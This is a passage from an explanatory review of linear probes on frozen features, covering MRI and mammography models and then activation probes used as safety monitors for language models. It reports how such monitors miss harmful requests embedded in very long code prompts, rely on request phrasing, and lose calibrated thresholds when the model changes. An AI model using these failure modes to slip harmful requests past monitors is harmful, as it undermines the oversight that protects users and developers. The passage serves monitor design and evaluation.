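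- **Skulls.** The brain-specific models had learned from scans with the skull digitally removed, which ten of the 17 datasets had not done. On the five relevant datasets without skulls, BrainIAC and BrainFM reached 55% and 64%, still well below SAM-Med3D at 75% and 3DINO at 81%.
- **Familiar data.** One of the ten test datasets may have been part of the broad models' pretraining data. Leaving it out did not remove their advantage over the untrained network.

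Each group has only two models, so the effect of variety remains a hypothesis. The broad models also differ from the brain-specific ones in ways these controls don't cover, and some developers haven't fully documented their pretraining data. The camera-trap experiments didn't show a simple benefit from more varied pretraining images.

The advantage was also much smaller for predicting sex, a subtler property than contrast. SAM-Med3D reached 69% on new datasets and 3DINO 65%, the same as MedicalNet and BrainFM and one percentage point above the untrained network. A team that chose 3DINO because it recognises MRI sequences well would have little reason to expect the same advantage in detecting disease. Luu and Tuchinov did not test disease labels, non-linear classifiers or full fine-tuning.

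Mammography offers some support for broad pretraining. Luu and Tuchinov cite *Benchmarking the robustness of foundation models for mammography under domain shift* (2026), which trained classifiers on 15 sets of frozen features from three datasets and tested them on twelve other datasets. Pretraining on mammograms did not guarantee robustness, and a general-purpose image network was competitive with the specialised ones.

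## Language model activations as features for classifiers

Language models also supply frozen features. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe trained on these activations can estimate whether a request is harmful or whether the model's own answer is false.

Probes are attractive as monitors because they are cheap. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that screening every request with a second language model might double the cost of running the system. A probe uses activations that the model being monitored already computes. In their tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes did about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

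A monitor will receive requests unlike those in its training data. When it misses a harmful one, the failure is easy to overlook because the request passes through just as a harmless one would. Developers also replace their models often and want to know whether an old probe still works on a new model.

### Three causes of failure

A probe gives each input a score and flags the inputs that score above a threshold. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

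Suppose a probe gives harmful requests scores of 3 or 4 and harmless ones −4 or −3, and flags any request that scores above 0. If every score is five points lower on new data, the probe misses all the harmful requests. They still score higher than all the harmless ones, so the AUC is still 1, and moving the threshold to −5 makes the probe classify every request correctly again.

Moving the threshold won't help if the probe learned a spurious pattern, such as a style of phrasing common to the harmful requests in its training set. If the activations lack the necessary information, even a new probe trained on them will fail. A team with some labelled examples of the new data can tell these cases apart by calculating the old probe's AUC on those examples, then training a new probe on some of them and testing it on the rest.

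| Cause | Old probe's AUC on new data | New probe's AUC on new data | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold moved | High | High | Choose a new threshold |
| The probe learned a spurious feature | Low | High | Train on more varied data |
| The features lack the information | Low | Low | Use other features |

The new probe serves the same purpose as the second linear head that Shi, Torr and colleagues used to measure bias in image features. If the probe fails, the information may still be available at another layer or token, in a form that a linear classifier can't use, or both.

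### From short prompts to long ones

A prompt has one vector per token, so a probe must pool them into a single score. The simplest method is to score every token and take the average, but this works badly when a short harmful request sits inside a long document. In a hypothetical example, a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 on each token, and the 899,900 tokens of computer code around it score −1 each. The whole prompt averages about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 that the code would average without the request.

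Kramár and colleagues tested this shift with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests embedded in code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks each probe missed and the share of harmless long prompts it flagged.

| Pooling method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
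|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts as well | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest weighted average of ten neighbouring tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

A probe can learn to give suspicious tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain a token that happens to score highly. One version of this design flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. A compromise is to average ten neighbouring tokens at a time and take the highest average.

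Changing the pooling method made it possible to detect most of the long attacks without any long training prompts, so the activations of individual tokens must contain information that the plain average loses. Kramár and colleagues report error rates at thresholds they chose on short prompts, so a new threshold might have caught some of the missed attacks. It probably wouldn't have made the plain average work, because ordinary differences between code files would hide a difference as small as the one in the invented example.

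Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Another option is to use a language model to classify the requests where the probe's prediction is least certain. Doing this for about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Error detectors moved between tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect wrong answers from four language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Their ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic, film roles and review sentiment.

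A probe's performance depends heavily on which token's activations it uses. If a model answers that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford and then describes the city, the activations at "Hartford" are more useful than those at the end of the text. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, moving the probe from the last token to the answer itself raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic.

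Orgad and colleagues then trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, as they would be if the probes had found a general signal of truth, but a simple baseline with no training usually did at least as well. The baseline was the lowest score that the language model had given to any token of the answer. The comparison favored the probes, because Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. They also counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that the probe had found a real signal with the opposite sign.

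This failure seems to have occurred because the probes learned signals that hold only for certain skills. Transfer worked better between tasks that require recalling facts, and between tasks that require common sense. The threshold cannot explain the failure, because AUC does not depend on it. Missing information cannot explain it either, because probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on had AUCs from 0.75 to 0.97 for the same Mistral model. The skill-specific signals fit the definition of a spurious feature, even though they do indicate errors in the task where the probe learned them. MRI sequences that differed along different directions in each dataset caused a similar problem.

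### Harmful requests from unseen datasets

Probes for harmful requests can rely on much cruder spurious features. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of seven language models, using one dataset of harmless requests and one of harmful ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43.4% of the requests in two unseen datasets of harmful requests.

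Wang and colleagues first tested whether a classifier needs activations. One that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, usually above 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the AdvBench dataset still flagged 79.4% of the rewritten requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probe flagged 4.0%. The probe therefore relied heavily on how requests in AdvBench are phrased.

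This is good evidence for a spurious feature, but that feature may not explain the whole collapse in accuracy on unseen datasets. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some harmful requests could have scored below it and still ranked above the harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether requests were harmful, and each model was at least 96.5% accurate on every dataset they tried. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But adding the question to the input changes the activations. A model may determine whether a request is harmful only when prompted to, so the original activations might not clearly encode whether it is. Training a new probe on the unseen datasets would test this more directly.

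David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried adding such a question to the input. They used 13 datasets and three language models, and always tested a probe on a dataset it had not been trained on. They appended a short instruction to each request and took the activations at the end of the instruction. They calculated AUC by comparing the harmful requests in each unseen dataset with the same set of harmless requests. The table shows the average change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with no added text.

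| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Telling the model to classify the input helped even when the labels were meaningless. David and Fomin found that harmful requests from different sources lay along different directions in Gemma's original activations, and that the instruction brought these directions closer together. In this analysis, the AUC of probes applied to a new source rose from 0.74 to 0.93. On the other two models, it was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. The language model's weights did not change, so features can become more robust without further pretraining.

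The gains are modest compared with the loss that an unseen dataset can cause. David and Fomin cite an earlier study by Fomin in which AUC was 8 to 16 points lower on unseen datasets than on familiar ones. In that study, features that identify the dataset did not account for the gap, so not every such loss comes from an obvious shortcut. Wang and colleagues found a far larger drop, but they trained each probe on only one harmful dataset, and accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall much further than AUC, so the two results are compatible.

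### A new model and an old threshold

So far the language model has stayed the same while the data changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested what happens when the model changes. It used four base models (pretrained models without instruction tuning). Each had two successors, one instruction-tuned and the other fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

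Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model with XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds use the same alarming words, as in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Each test used types of prompt that the probe had not trained on. When Tsatsos applied the unchanged probes to the successors, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, from starting values between 0.878 and 0.931. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

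The activations had nevertheless changed considerably. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A rotation can do less damage than it seems to. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction rotates by an angle θ, then

probit of new AUC = cos θ × probit of the AUC of a probe trained on the successor

When θ is 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87, and an AUC of 0.90 falls only to about 0.87. The probes transferred to the reasoning models did slightly better than this formula predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that a probe ignores. Their continued accuracy also fits the finding that language models keep many of their biases through instruction tuning.

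New prompts reduced the probes' performance more than a new model did. The base models' probes had AUCs of only 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.640 for a classifier that used only the text. On XSTest, the probes had beaten the best text-only classifier by at least 0.149. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they apparently still relied partly on alarming language.

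Tsatsos then chose a threshold at which the probes detected 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At the same threshold, they detected only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. They detected far more at the default threshold, so the chosen one must have been too strict for the new data, possibly because the probes had been trained on XSTest and classifiers tend to give extreme scores to their own training examples. A less strict threshold would detect more toxic prompts, but because AUC had also fallen, it would flag more harmless ones too.

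A probe's threshold may not transfer perfectly between models. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. AUC barely changed, which suggests that the scores shifted upwards. A team that reuses a probe on a new model should check its false alarms as well as its AUC.

### A probe that keeps its advantage

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) report more robust error detection on a narrower task. Each prompt listed eight pairs of words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about which word was paired with a given word from the list. The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt, so a language model could not answer from memorised facts.

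When the models gave a wrong answer, a linear probe still identified the right one about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random among the eight listed words. In a control experiment, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and changed only the question. The probe's answer tended to change with the question, which would not happen if the probe had only learned to pick a recent word. This suggests that the features contained the information needed to answer correctly in many of these cases.

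To detect errors, they compared the probe's answer with the model's:

score = probe's confidence if the two answers agree, or −(probe's confidence) if they disagree

A low score suggests an error. On familiar data, this score had an AUC 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, averaged over 16 models. The probes were then frozen and tested on six models after a single change to the task, which was either new words in the pairs, ordinary prose between the list and the question, or a different amount of intervening text. The score still had the higher AUC on all six models under each change, by an average of 0.100. With two changes at once, it had the higher AUC on five of the six.

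These shifts leave the task unchanged, whereas Orgad and colleagues moved probes between tasks that require different skills. That probably explains much of the difference in results. The score's advantage over the model's confidence also doesn't mean that its AUC stayed the same, because both methods could have become less accurate. On familiar data, the score was not clearly better than another simple measure, based on how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

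### Controls with untrained networks

Even if a probe works on new data, pretraining may not have produced the features it uses. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains that a network with random weights computes many different non-linear combinations of its input. Given enough of them, a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property of the input. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a probe needed only about 100 features from an untrained network to be nearly perfect.

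They therefore compare pretrained networks with untrained ones of the same architecture. For the image network DINOv3, they generated scenes of people and animals and trained linear probes to predict their positions. The pretrained network reached an R² of 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the untrained network's score to 0.66, so a poorly tuned probe on the untrained network can exaggerate the benefit of pretraining.

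Kutluozen and colleagues also reverse the prediction and ask how well the positions predict the features:

reverse R² = 1 − (variation in the features that the positions leave unexplained / total variation in the features)

Pretraining increased the share of variation in the representation explained by position from 0.02 in the untrained network to 0.18 in the pretrained one. Most of the variation still came from other factors, which could affect predictions when conditions change.

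In their last test, Kutluozen and colleagues applied the probes to scenes drawn in another style. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one, so pretraining gave about the same advantage in both styles. However, the predictions were on the wrong scale, and R² fell as low as −58.8 before the researchers rescaled the predictions with labelled examples. This is similar to a classifier's threshold no longer suiting new data, except that the probe predicts a number instead of a class.

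An untrained control can't show whether a probe on a pretrained network uses a spurious feature, because pretrained features can represent phrasing very well. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only image networks and left language models to future work. Wang and colleagues' probes on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B are a partial substitute, since that layer does little beyond representing the tokens. These probes were 97.9% accurate on familiar data, compared with 99.5% for probes on the last layer. The first-layer probes detected 23.3% of unseen harmful requests, and the last-layer probes detected 41.7%.
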